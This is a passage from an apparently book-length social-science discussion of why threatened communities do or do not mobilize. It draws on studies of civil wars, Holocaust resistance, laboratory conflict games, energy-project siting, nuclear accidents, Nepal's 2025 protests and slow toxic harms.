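The rebels killed slightly more civilians than the Germans and the militias did. So part of the danger a man could escape by joining the rebels came from the rebels.

Even so, the fighters on both sides together equalled only about 6 percent of the region's men of military age, so equal danger did not lead most men to fight. Kalyvas and Kocher suggest that rebels often turn people away because they are short of weapons and food and do not want recruits who only seek protection. People may also misjudge the risks or refuse to leave their families.

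### The Phoenix Program error

Kalyvas and Kocher's most striking evidence came from Vietnam, but it rests on an error in the data. The Phoenix Program was an American and South Vietnamese effort to identify clandestine Vietcong agents so that police and soldiers could capture them, kill them or persuade them to defect. It left a database of more than 73,000 suspects. Officials labelled a suspect "confirmed" if three sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified him.

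In the data from 1971 onward, about 20 percent of unconfirmed suspects had died, compared with 4.5 percent of confirmed ones. Kalyvas and Kocher inferred that real agents knew how to escape and innocent people did not. They estimated that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent.

Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found that the database mixes two kinds of record. Officials entered some suspects while they were still at large and kept dossiers on them, which could include a confirmation. They entered others only after the suspects had died, been captured or defected, and these records did not cover confirmation. When the old files were converted to a modern format, the missing values became "No", so 48,074 people entered this second way were counted as unconfirmed.

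The original study contained one sign of the problem. Kalyvas and Kocher reported that the database gave a current address for nearly 64 percent of confirmed suspects but for fewer than 1 percent of unconfirmed ones. They thought this was because the authorities had tried harder to find the confirmed group. The two kinds of record probably explain that gap as well.

Douglass concludes that the database cannot show whether innocent people were in more or less danger than the Vietcong. About half of the people the program recorded as killed, captured or defected had not been on any blacklist, but that does not mean they were innocent. For example, the security forces had never heard of one man who defected in 1971, although he had been a full Communist Party member for about twenty years.

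Without the Phoenix result, the claim that staying out can be as dangerous as joining depends on one Greek region and a collection of historical cases. Kalyvas and Kocher also apply the claim only to guerrilla wars, and accept that people can usually make themselves much safer during a riot or violent protest by staying home, unless the attackers are looking for people like them. In most of the movements that sociologists study, A is therefore small, and the threat of a larger shared loss does little to increase it.

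### When repression deters and when it provokes

Kalyvas and Kocher call violence selective when the authorities must decide that a particular person is guilty before targeting him, and indiscriminate when they target people for belonging to a group or living in a certain place. The distinction does not depend on the number of victims. Phoenix was selective in intent but affected tens of thousands of people, and a small massacre can be indiscriminate.

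Selective repression deters people from joining because it makes joining more dangerous but not abstaining. Indiscriminate repression makes abstaining dangerous too, but that does not automatically lead people to rebel. If soldiers shell a whole valley, marchers and non-marchers suffer alike, and the gap between J and A stays the same.

Indiscriminate violence gives people a private reason to join when the rebels can shield their members from it. In the table's last row, everyone suffers an extra $190 of harm. If the rebels could warn and hide their members well enough to cut their harm to $10, joining would cost $210 and abstaining $190. The farmer would then join, because the $20.50 in favor of joining would slightly exceed the $20 difference in cost.

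Where rebels are too weak to protect anyone, Kalyvas and Kocher expect people to flee, as they did in Darfur, or to side with the government, as many did in Guatemala, Peru and Chechnya. Where rebels are stronger, they can use the government's violence to enforce their own rules. The Vietcong, for example, punished people who evaded Vietcong taxes by forcing them to stay in hamlets that the government was shelling.

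Repression can also lead people to join rebels out of anger, even if the rebels protect no one. A study of occupied Greece that Kalyvas and Kocher quote gives both safety and anger as reasons for joining. When the Germans burned villages, many men had nowhere to go but the guerrilla bands, and when they killed women, children and old men, survivors wanted revenge. People who join for safety should stop joining once the rebels can no longer provide it, but those who want revenge may continue.

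Governments often try to use violence selectively but fail because they depend on informers, who may have grudges or debts. An American adviser in Vietnam recalled a man who had freed his family from three generations of debt by denouncing their creditors. Kalyvas argues that selective violence works mainly if people believe it is accurate. To deter a farmer from marching, a government has to convince him that he will be safe if he stays home, and he will stop believing that when the police take away a neighbour who stayed home.

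Researchers disagree about how repression affects rebellion. Tullock expected more repression to mean less rebellion. Others have argued that unrest peaks at intermediate levels of repression, or that severe repression provokes more unrest. Kalyvas and Kocher expect rebels to recruit easily where the state is absent, to struggle where it punishes accurately, and to recruit easily where it is extremely violent, provided the rebel organization survives.

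Cross-country comparisons give some support to the idea that severe repression backfires, but they are inconclusive, and better local data have not settled the matter. Kalyvas and Kocher cite Jason Lyall's evidence that indiscriminate violence may have been effective against Chechen rebels, and a study of Nepal by Quy-Toan Do and Lakshmi Iyer that reached the opposite conclusion. Differences in the rebels' ability to protect civilians might explain these conflicting results, but researchers would have to measure that ability separately to test this.

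### Resistance during the Holocaust

Jews under Nazi rule were in mortal danger whether or not they resisted. *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (Einwohner and Maher, 2011) compares the Warsaw Ghetto and the Sobibór death camp, where Jews revolted, with the Łódź Ghetto and the Bełżec death camp, where they did not. The study found mass resistance only when and where Jews had correctly assessed the threats facing them.

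The actual severity of the threat cannot explain the difference, because in all four places the Germans killed nearly everyone they held. But people act on the danger they perceive, and the Germans worked hard to deceive their victims. In Łódź, which was cut off from its surroundings, many people hoped that their work for the German war economy would keep them alive. Anyone who believed this had good reason not to revolt, because a revolt would almost certainly have led to their deaths.

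In the summer of 1942, the Germans deported most of the people in the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka death camp, and those who remained learned what had happened there. By the time of the uprising in April 1943, many no longer thought that obedience would save them. Under the rule, J and A had become almost equal, so a sense of honour or a slight chance of escape could be enough to decide whether a person joined.

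Einwohner and Maher distinguish five dimensions of threat. In a ghetto, these roughly correspond to how terrible the harm would be (severity), when it would come (temporality), whether it would reach people like oneself (applicability), whether anyone could change it (malleability), and whether the reports of it were believable (credibility). A mistake about any of them could matter. For example, someone might have believed that the Germans were murdering Jews in another town but still thought his own ghetto was too useful to destroy.

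Four cases cannot show how much accurate knowledge contributed by itself. People often learned of the killings through underground networks that could also obtain weapons and plan a revolt, so knowledge and organization tended to go together. The Germans also punished whole groups for one person's resistance, so a rebel risked other people's lives as well as his own. The rule leaves out this risk to others because it includes only private harm.

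Knowledge did not lead everyone to fight, either. In Warsaw, several hundred armed fighters rose up in a ghetto of roughly 50,000 people, while most of the others hid in bunkers. In Vilna, which was near dense forests, members of the underground fled to join the partisans.

### Attack and defence in the laboratory

Historical cases cannot show how the same people would have behaved without the threat. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* makes this point about field research on conflict, where the evidence is correlational and open to several explanations. In laboratory games, researchers can randomly assign who faces a threat.

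De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) recruited 276 people on a university campus for *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* and put them in groups of three. Each group of attackers faced a group of defenders. Everyone received 20 experimental euros per round and decided how many to contribute to their group's fund. They lost whatever they contributed. If the attackers' fund was larger than the defenders', the attackers took all the money the defenders had kept and shared it. Otherwise, people on both sides kept what they had not contributed. The instructions used neutral words such as "investments" and "Group A".

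In the game, the attackers stand to win exactly what the defenders stand to lose, so the gain and the loss are the same size, unlike in the letters and alerts about abortion and immigration.

De Dreu and colleagues compared the results with the game's equilibrium, in which no player could expect to earn more by changing only their own choices. In equilibrium, three attackers contribute a total of about 10.15 euros and three defenders about 9.77, or a little over 3 euros each, and attackers win 32.45 percent of rounds.

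In the ordinary rounds of the experiment, defenders gave slightly more than the equilibrium prediction, and attackers fell short of theirs by nearly three times as much. Attackers won 22.5 percent of these rounds. This pattern of giving is at least as much evidence of reluctance to attack as of eagerness to defend.

Defenders seldom contributed nothing, but this may reflect self-interest rather than loyalty. If everyone cared only about their own earnings, an attacker in equilibrium would give nothing 53 percent of the time and a defender only about 1 percent. An attacker who gives nothing is sure to keep his 20 euros, while a defender who gives nothing may lose all of his.

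Loss aversion might explain why people departed from the equilibrium, but so might an ordinary dislike of risk, which the equilibrium calculation assumes people do not have. A cautious person would tend to contribute more to defence, which is a little like buying insurance, and less to an attack, which is more like buying a lottery ticket.

De Dreu and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people could pay to fine members of their own group, with each euro they spent costing the other person three. This reduced the share of attackers who gave nothing from 23 to 13 percent, but attackers did not win more often. In another experiment, group members decided one after another and could see what the previous person had given. Attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent. Neither change had much effect on how much defenders gave.

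Attackers therefore seem to have lost partly because they could not coordinate. If they give slightly less in total than the defenders, they waste everything they gave, so each attacker needs to know when the others will give a lot. This fits Tilly's suggestion that pursuing an opportunity takes more organizing than resisting a threat.

Later experiments confirm that people give more to defence than to attack. In the condition of *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* that required leaders to state their group's position truthfully, defenders held out in 75.38 percent of rounds and attackers free-rode more often. *Political games of attack and defence* reviews several such experiments and concludes that groups seeking change have a worse free-rider problem than groups defending the status quo.

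The finding that attackers give less than the equilibrium predicts is less well established. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, both sides gave more than predicted, though defenders still gave more than attackers. Attackers also gave considerably more when their own environment was unpredictable, so insecurity can make people more willing to attack as well as to defend.

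### When people can leave

The defenders in De Dreu's game cannot escape, but many threatened people can, which limits the harm they expect from abstaining to the cost of leaving. In the table's third row, staying home costs the farmer $190, so he joins. If he could instead move in with a cousin in the city for a total of $30, joining, at $200, would cost him $170 more than leaving, so he would leave.

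*Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* (Snijder, Gross and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 602 people in total, that added such an exit to the game. In the first, 122 defenders said whether they would leave at each possible price. When leaving was free, 92 percent chose to go, but over 90 percent chose to stay when it cost more than half of their 20 units.

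The second experiment had 240 participants, who played 40 rounds with exit prices of 5, 7 or 10 units. Defenders were more likely to stay when leaving cost more, when they were more willing to take risks, and when they had defended themselves successfully in the previous round. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an early victory could help a movement by making people more likely to stay.

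The third experiment, also with 240 people, tested whether defenders would abandon group members who were trapped. When everyone could leave, 72 percent did. When one or two members were trapped, only 39 percent of the others left. Concern for others therefore kept many people from leaving who otherwise would have.

In Snijder and colleagues' study, 36 percent of the people who stayed when others were trapped contributed less than the exit price, so they may have been hoping to benefit from what the trapped members gave. The other 64 percent contributed at least that much, so even a successful defence left them no better off than leaving would have. This suggests that they wanted to help.

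People with stronger concern for others stayed more often and gave more. Attackers responded by giving more too, which made the fighting costlier for both sides.

Exit is rarely as simple outside the laboratory. Kalyvas and Kocher note that farmers in civil wars depend on their land and abandon it only under great pressure, and that soldiers may shoot men of military age who try to flee. In a peaceful setting such as the dam town, people with savings or relatives elsewhere could leave most easily. A movement might then lose some of its most capable organizers, and many of those who stayed would have few resources for a campaign.

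### From three people to millions

The most important difference between the games and a mass movement is p, the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome. In a group of three, it often does. If the farmer had a 1 in 10 chance of being decisive, that chance would be worth $5,000 to him, and he would march despite the police even if he felt no pride and was safe at home. The games therefore leave out most of the problem Olson described.

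The games also remove other obstacles. Players know exactly what the attackers can take and when they will strike, and they learn after every round how much their group gave. They don't need to be recruited or to find out whether their neighbours are angry too. Participants in the 2016 experiments earned an average of €3.62 from playing, plus €10 for attending, so the results cannot show how people behave when they might lose their homes or their lives.

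De Dreu and colleagues warn that their conclusions may depend on the game's rules. For instance, everyone started each round with a fresh 20 euros, while a real group may not survive its first defeat. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, they compared their results with data on wolf packs, hostile takeovers, and disputes between states since 1816. Aggressors won or gained a compromise in 18 percent of the 1,296 disputes that involved an aggressor and a defender and had a clear outcome.

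That comparison is weak evidence about free riding among the millions of people in those states, because states can tax and conscript and so do not depend on volunteers. The calculation also counts the 985 disputes that ended in stalemate as successes for the defender, even if nobody had to organize a strong defence.

The experiments are probably a better guide to the small groups within a movement, such as a few neighbours deciding whether to guard a road against bulldozers. Each of them can see who came, and one more person may be enough to stop a truck. But a group that cooperates well can still free-ride on other groups. A village where every family helps guard the road may leave the march on the capital to the next village.

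## Why many threatened communities do not mobilize

Much of the evidence for the threat view comes from people who did protest, so it cannot show how often threatened people do not. If new dams threatened a thousand towns, a researcher who studied only the towns that protested would find a threat behind every protest, whether fifty towns protested or nine hundred.

Social scientists call this mistake "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they have the outcome to be explained. McAdam argues in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success* that it is a serious problem in research on how movements begin, because it makes movements look more common than they are and hides the conditions that determine whether one starts. McAdam and Boudet (2012) remark in *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects* that a newcomer who read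 the literature would think American communities were "awash in protest activity". The evidence for opportunity, including Goodwin's fifty cases, has the same bias.

McAdam's remedy is to start with communities "at risk" of mobilizing and see which of them do. These communities are hard to find because nobody records protests that did not happen.

### Twenty communities

*To Act or Not to Act*, by the sociologists Rachel Wright and Hilary Boudet (2012), examines 20 communities chosen using a federal database of environmental impact statements, which American law requires for projects that could seriously harm the environment. Most of the communities faced plans for a terminal to receive liquefied natural gas from ships. Because the database lists projects rather than protests, a community could enter the sample whether or not anyone had objected.

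The researchers read newspaper stories, gathered census data and interviewed people on all sides of each proposal. They found a protest movement in 10 communities and little or no mobilization in the other 10, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*.

A related book, McAdam and Boudet's *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012), applies a stricter standard and finds far less opposition. Only one of the 20 communities produced a movement by that standard, and McAdam describes it as short-lived and very tame. The communities held 28 protests in all, 24 of them in that one place, and nobody was arrested or hurt. At least 15 communities therefore held no protest, so at least five of the ten movements in the article must have used other means, presumably letters and public hearings.

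The broader count is a fair measure of how often threatened people act together, since neighbours who organize to pack a public hearing have mobilized. The stricter count better measures how often they protest in the streets. One in twenty is very low for places where, as McAdam notes, some forty years of research would have led scholars to expect considerable conflict.

### What separated action from inaction

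McAdam and Boudet built threat into their study by choosing communities where the Environmental Protection Agency regarded every project as a significant environmental risk. To explain why the communities responded differently, they used five other measures, which Carter and Fusco (2017) describe in *Western Newfoundland's Anti-Fracking Campaign*.

Two of the five measures concern capability. Political opportunity was greater if elected officials would make the decision, if an election was near, and if the officials were local, because local politicians answer to fewer voters. Civic capacity combined the number of nonprofit organizations per resident, voter turnout, and the share of people with a college education. The other three measures describe the community's circumstances: whether a similar industry already operated there, whether residents had opposed a similar project in the previous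 five years, and whether unemployment was high and incomes low.

McAdam and Boudet analysed these scores with the same fuzzy-set method as the pipeline study, but looked for combinations of conditions that were sufficient for mobilization. A community's score on a combination is its lowest score on any of the conditions in it. If a town scores 0.8 for having no similar industry, 0.7 for civic capacity and 0.9 for political opportunity, it scores 0.7 on the combination. The combination counts as sufficient if, in all or nearly all communities, this score is no higher than the score for opposition.

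They found four combinations that led to mobilization and three that led to inaction.

| Outcome | Similar industry | Past opposition | Economic hardship | Civic capacity | Political opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilized | No | Either | No | High | High |
| Mobilized | No | Yes | No | High | Either |
| Mobilized | No | Yes | Yes | Limited | High |
| Mobilized | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Limited |
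| Stayed passive | Yes | No | Either | Limited | Limited |
| Stayed passive | Yes | Yes | No | Either | Either |
| Stayed passive | No | No | Yes | Limited | Limited |

No single condition appears in all four of the combinations that led to mobilization. Political opportunity is part of only two, and in the fourth row people mobilized despite having little of it. Among poor industrial towns with limited capacity and opportunity, those that had fought a project before mobilized and the others stayed passive.

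The table leaves out how dangerous each project was. The researchers think a community's circumstances matter partly because they affect whether people see a danger. Residents who have lived beside a gas plant for years without an accident may regard another one as normal, and people who need work may think mainly of the jobs. In almost a third of the 20 communities, residents came to welcome the project. Contexts' *Frack Yes* describes research by Colin Jerolmack and Edward Walker on a rural Pennsylvania community that also welcomed fracking, which fractures underground rock to release oil or gas. Many residents of these places expected to gain from the projects, even though an outside observer would have coded their communities as threatened.

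The particular combinations are less certain than the general point. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of communities, so some rows may describe only one or two places. The sixth row is also odd because it implies that among industrial towns with a past fight, the better-off ones stayed passive, although McAdam and Boudet expected prosperous communities to be more willing to reject a project.

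Boudet's earlier thesis, *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting* (2010), found a larger role for the size of the threat. She examined two gas-terminal proposals in California in depth, then 11 more selected at random from around the country. Communities with ample resources mobilized whatever the level of threat or opportunity, but in those with few or moderate resources, mobilization depended on higher levels of both. Boudet also found that projects could fail without any mobilization. Companies had proposed more than 50 terminals since 2000, and only five were operating when she wrote. Residents who expected a proposal to fail anyway had little reason to fight it.

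### An unexpected campaign in Newfoundland

Carter and Fusco applied the seven combinations to a new case. In late 2012, a small company, Shoal Point Energy, told residents of western Newfoundland that it wanted to frack there, including beside a national park. The region was poor, with no fracking industry and little experience of opposing such projects. It most closely matches the last row of the table, so it should have stayed passive.

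Instead, people who had never been activists began meeting around kitchen tables. A public forum in April 2013 drew hundreds of people, and about 400 came to hear a critic of fracking from Alberta that September. In November, the province stopped accepting applications for fracking. An independent panel later recommended so many conditions that fracking became unlikely.

Carter and Fusco credit local organizers, who made up for their inexperience by learning from campaigns elsewhere and chose arguments that suited their neighbours. They talked about drinking water, because older residents remembered carrying it from wells in buckets. They hardly mentioned climate change, which one organizer called "important, but abstract". When the company promised jobs, they replied that fracking would endanger existing jobs in fishing and tourism.

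The case does not flatly contradict the table, because Carter and Fusco rated the region's civic capacity and political opportunity as moderate, not limited, and a provincial election was due in 2015. They also chose the region because it had mobilized, so they cannot show how often determined organizers succeed in such places. Their research project may have helped the campaign, since it had supported a workshop in the region in April 2012 where some of the future leaders got to know one another. Still, the campaign shows that organizers can change whether people see a project as a threat, which a table of fixed local conditions cannot capture.

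### Someone to blame

People who agree that something is harming them may still not know whom to protest against. In Russia in the 1990s, employers often paid wages months late or not at all. At the peak, the problem affected about 70 percent of the workforce, and workers were owed some $10 billion, according to Javeline's *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003). Public protest was nevertheless limited.

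Javeline's explanation is that the cause was hard to pin down. An unpaid worker could blame the factory's director, the customers who had not paid the factory, the regional authorities or the government in Moscow, each of whom could blame another. *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline, 2003) uses a nationwide survey of 2,026 adults from 1998, when the crisis was at its height. Russians who blamed specific culprits, or named specific people who ought to solve the problem, had protested more than those who did not. Organizers' efforts made more difference among people whose blame was vague, perhaps because organizers could give them someone specific to blame.

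The survey has the advantage of including the many people who stayed home. But respondents answered it only once, so it cannot establish whether protesters blamed someone before they joined or only afterward. Someone who went to a march against the regional governor might have learned there that the governor was to blame.

Blame is not enough either. McAdam recounts an experiment by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina (1982), who paid 33 groups to take part in what they described as research on community standards. An oil company was supposedly taking a petrol station away from its owner on moral grounds. The person in charge put increasing pressure on participants to make statements that would help the company in court. By the end, it was obvious who was doing wrong and that the group was being used, but slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. McAdam attributes much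 of the groups' difficulty to their lack of an existing group identity.

### Belief that action can work

People may also stay home because they think protest is useless, even when they know exactly whom to blame. Psychologists call the belief that a group can get what it wants by acting together "group efficacy." In the dam town's calculation, this is the farmers' own estimate of d, the amount by which protest would lower the chance of the dam. If they wrongly estimate d at zero, they will act as if protest could not help.

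Success elsewhere can raise people's estimate of their own chances. *Civic Participation in Chinese Cyberpolitics* examines opposition in China to plants that make para-xylene, a chemical used in polyester. Opponents cited earlier protests in other Chinese cities as a template and as a sign that they might win too. High turnout at a movement's own first action can have the same effect. An estimated 90 to 95 percent of Black riders observed the one-day bus boycott in Montgomery that began the longer campaign. McAdam thinks that if only half had taken part, people would have felt deflated and the movement might have died.

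Whether fear and anger lead to action seems to depend on this belief too. *How to Sound the Alarms* (Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz, 2020) reviews research finding that anger does not lead people into politics if they lack skills and resources. Among Arab Americans, those with moderate fear were more likely to act, while high fear deterred people. Learning more about an injustice can even make people less active if they mainly learn how powerless they are.

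Much of the evidence linking confidence in the group to participation is correlational, and taking part may itself make people more confident. Vasi and Macy's experiment provides stronger causal evidence, since a warning increased participation only when it was paired with an assurance that the group could succeed. Even people who firmly believe in the group can still be tempted to free-ride.

### The peaks of Latino protest

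The central finding of research on Latino politics in the United States is that threats to the group lead Latinos to naturalize, vote and protest. But Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz point out that this research concentrates on two episodes that produced mass mobilization: California's ballot measures of the mid-1990s, which targeted immigrants and minorities, and the federal bill that provoked the marches of 2006. They argue that theories built on these episodes overpredict how often threat leads to collective action.

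Some scholars also criticize how researchers measure threat. Many studies treat everyone in a state with harsh immigration policies as threatened, without asking individuals what they perceive. Advocates in those states may be campaigning for better policies at the same time, so a rise in activism could be partly a response to hope.

Studies of quieter periods have found that people withdraw. Latinos who fear that a relative will be deported, including some who are citizens themselves, may avoid doctors, public transport, the police and their children's teachers. Researchers call this "cautious citizenship". Some of the same people will still join a protest, where they are more anonymous than in a doctor's office.

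Whether people mobilize also depends on the kind of threat. Zepeda-Millán and others argue that immigration raids make mobilization harder, while proposed laws make it easier because people have time to stop them. Zepeda-Millán also argues that people mobilize more readily against a threat from a single source, which fits Javeline's finding about blame. A bill in Congress, for example, has named sponsors, and its opponents have until the vote to defeat it.

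Deportations under President Obama had none of these advantages because they were routine and had reached about two million. But the Not1More campaign of 2013 organized against them by presenting each one as an injustice. Its demand was also realistic because Obama had already used his executive powers to protect some young immigrants and could do so again. The campaign won a wider programme of protection, but the courts blocked the part covering parents before it took effect.

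### Whether the threat view survives

The 20 communities are strong evidence against the idea that serious danger reliably produces protest. Scholars who emphasize threat can reply that their arguments don't depend on that idea. Almeida accepts that people must first define a harm and blame someone for it, and he cites theories in which whether hardship leads to sustained protest depends on how it fits a community's moral beliefs. *Threat, Competition, and Mobilizing Structures* studies the Ku Klux Klan in 1960s North Carolina, where the Klan mobilized more than in the rest of the South combined. Its model treats threat as necessary but adds other conditions, such as a history of racial violence, to explain where threat led to action.

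Low rates of mobilization are also compatible with threat or opportunity having a large effect. McAdam's account of how a movement begins has roughly four steps: people come to share a view of the threat, they turn an existing group to the new purpose, they choose an unconventional tactic, and their first action succeeds. If each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, only 1 threatened community in 16 would produce a movement. A community with no threat or opportunity would presumably not take even the first step.

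Another reply is that communities that welcomed their project should not count as threatened, because they did not see it as a threat. If six communities did so, all among the ten passive ones, then 10 of the other 14 mobilized by the broader count, but still only 1 of the 14 by the stricter count. McAdam agrees that perceived threats are what matter, but this defence can become circular if researchers infer the perception from the protest. The projects dated from 2000 to 2005 and the research ran from 2006 to 2011, so people who had fought a terminal may also have remembered being more frightened than they were.

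The result doesn't support opportunity theory either. McAdam writes that for every opening that seems to have set off a movement, countless others did not. He does think opportunity matters more for disadvantaged groups, who live with threats every day, so threats rarely prompt them to act. The 2006 marches are hard to fit into this account, and so is Black Lives Matter, which McAdam himself describes as a response to the threat of police violence.

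The study limits the threat view, but it does not test Tilly's claim that people mobilize more readily against a loss than for an equal gain, because it does not include communities that had to organize to win a benefit of similar size.

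## Whether slow harms mobilize people as sudden ones do

Each of the 20 communities that McAdam and Boudet studied faced a specific company's plan, which residents could fight before officials decided on it. Many serious harms involve no such decision. Under the decree, the dam town's fields would flood in two years, but a river eroding its banks might take the same land a metre at a time without any announcement.

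The dam would probably provoke more opposition than the river, for several reasons. A sudden harm disrupts routines, and everyone hears of it in the same week. Each farmer knows that his neighbours have noticed it too, so he can expect some of them to come if he calls a meeting. Someone who has watched the river for ten years may be just as worried, but he has no reason to call a meeting this month rather than next year. A sudden harm also often has a culprit, such as the minister who signed the decree. These reasons concern attention and coordination, so they would apply even if people valued the two losses equally.

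A sudden harm can also work against protesters, because it may be complete before anyone can respond. A slow one gives them years to gather evidence and build an organization.

### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) wrote about "suddenly imposed grievances" after studying the communities around Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear power station where one of two reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Local opposition had been small until then. Time magazine reported that about 100 people rallied in May 1977 and released balloons with tags warning that fallout might travel as far as the balloons did. Just after the accident, 2,500 people gathered on Boston Common for a rally that organizers had planned only two days earlier, according to The Harvard Crimson. A 1982 case study for the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, found that two existing antinuclear groups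 gained many members and that residents founded three new groups close to the plant.

The physical harm was slight. The case study estimates that nobody off the site received more extra radiation than people in the area get from natural sources in a year. But about 144,000 people, or 39 percent of those living within 15 miles, left their homes. The governor had advised only pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave.

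Walsh did not think a sudden grievance was enough by itself to mobilize people. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985) quotes his view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". Such an ideology was available at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources, cites an October 1978 poll in which Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their community by 56 to 35 percent.

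Even so, Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, found that 87 percent of the residents who opposed restarting the undamaged reactor belonged to no organized group. About a quarter of those who stayed out had self-interested reasons of the kind Olson described. Slightly more did not know that any group was active, even though the accident had made news around the world. The measure is strict, since people who signed petitions or went to a march still counted as free riders unless they also joined a group.

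Participation then fell while opposition to the plant grew. According to the NRC case study, membership of the group Three Mile Island Alert dropped from about 700 just after the accident to about 400 two years later, with only 25 to 30 people still very active. Yet a local college found that the share of people opposed to running either reactor on nuclear fuel rose from 35 percent in 1979 to 44 percent in March 1980. Some members had concluded that the plant would be a threat for many years and that they could not keep working so intensely indefinitely.

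### Moral shocks

An accident may also reach people activists would never have met. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1995) used the term "moral shock" for an event or piece of information that outrages people enough to incline them to act, whether or not they know anyone in the movement. They found that animal-rights protesters more often credited their involvement to things they had read or seen, while antinuclear protesters had more often come through friends and earlier activism.

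In *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared four local protest groups around Three Mile Island. In two communities, people mostly formed alliances around the shared grievance instead of recruiting through established networks. In the other two, which were larger, activists drew on existing friendships, and many had protested before. A shock like the nuclear accident there can therefore partly make up for a weak organizational base, though four groups are too few to show how often this happens.

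The idea also applies to slow harms, because learning about a harm can itself be a shock. How suddenly people discover a harm may matter more than how suddenly it happens. A photograph, for example, can show someone in a moment what has gone on in laboratories for decades.

### The same accident in four countries

The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 sent radioactive clouds across Europe. If sudden grievances were enough to mobilize people, the accident should have produced similar protest wherever it was felt. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) tested this in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* by counting the antinuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries.

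Protest surged in West Germany. In Switzerland, the number of protests rose slightly and the number of participants rose more clearly. In France, the number of protests rose slightly but participation did not increase significantly, and in the Netherlands neither changed. German officials at Kehl, on the Rhine, banned children from playing on the grass and left the lettuces in the ground. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, French officials declared very similar lettuces harmless.

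Average radiation doses from Chernobyl were lower in France and the Netherlands than in Germany, so the grievance was not quite the same. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that hot spots appeared all over Europe and that nobody could assess the danger reliably in the first weeks. They attribute the different reactions to the condition of each country's anti-nuclear movement when the accident happened. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the Social Democrats already supported them. The French movement was marginal, and every major party there supported nuclear power.

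The Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new reactors, which would have given protesters a target. With an election approaching, it postponed the decision, and only a few dozen people came to the few rallies that followed. Switzerland postponed its most controversial reactor that October, and protest there did not grow further. Sudden grievances therefore seem to mobilize people only when there is something nearby they can try to stop, and a government can remove that target by delaying a decision.

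### Nepal's social media ban

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Four days later, thousands of mostly young people demonstrated in Kathmandu and other cities. Police shot into the crowds, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day protesters set fire to the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

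Nepal's social media ban explains the timing of the protests better than their cause. Many young Nepalis could not find work at home, and the same few ageing politicians had led successive governments amid corruption scandals. In the weeks before the ban, users had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary people's lives. If the ban had been the main grievance, lifting it should have calmed the protests. Instead, they grew larger and more destructive, most likely because the killing of protesters had given people a second and far worse sudden grievance.

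A decree alone was not enough to set off a revolt. Nepal had also banned TikTok, one of its most popular platforms, in November 2023, and that ban lasted nine months without an uprising. The 2025 order covered far more platforms, including those that families used to reach relatives working abroad, and it came while anger about privilege was already spreading online. People could also connect the order to that anger more easily, because the government seemed to be silencing those who mocked it. The two bans differed in so many ways, and the police opened fire only in 2025, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

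### Living with a slow harm

Some communities live for decades with harms far greater than the radiation that escaped from Three Mile Island and never protest against them. In the LLILAS Portal, Javier Auyero describes Flammable, a shantytown on the edge of Buenos Aires beside one of Argentina's largest petrochemical complexes, a hazardous-waste incinerator and an unmonitored landfill. Residents are exposed to lead, which mainly affects children, and to the carcinogens chromium and benzene. Yet many doubt that anything is wrong with them. One 70-year-old who had raised three children there and been inside many of the chemical plants reported no health problems. Others did not know what symptoms to look for.

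Auyero and his co-author Débora Swistun, who grew up in the settlement, call this "toxic uncertainty". *The Social Production of Toxic Uncertainty* (2008) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork and attributes the uncertainty partly to the ambiguity of pollution itself, since illness comes late and has many possible causes. People also judge risks through their relationships and daily routines. Powerful outsiders add to the uncertainty through what the article calls a "labor of confusion". Residents of Flammable therefore lack an agreed fact and someone to blame, both of which a sudden accident usually supplies.

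Better information might not be enough to mobilize people, however. *Living At Risk* (Hernandez and Auyero, 2019) describes a poor neighbourhood in Esmeraldas, Ecuador, next to the country's largest refinery. Residents know about the danger and call the refinery a time bomb. One mother explained that she had to get her children fed and to school today before she could worry about illness in twenty years. Hernandez and Auyero compare daily routines to a horse's blinders because routines keep people's attention on the next task.

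The people of Esmeraldas have campaigned for services for two decades, recently won their first paved road, and are organizing to get legal title to their land. They pursue these gains but do not campaign for a clean-up, which reverses the pattern Tilly expected. A clean-up might also threaten the homes they built after earlier displacement, if officials decided nobody should live there.

The two settlements show that people can live with slow harm for a long time without protesting. But Auyero and Swistun set out to explain why people did not protest, so their case is biased in the opposite direction from the studies that began with a movement. Almeida notes that in the United States, by contrast, thousands of local groups have organized since the 1980s against lead, pesticides, incinerators and polluted air. Most of these campaigns get no national coverage, so event counts taken from newspapers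 probably miss much of the opposition to slow harms.

### Shifting baselines

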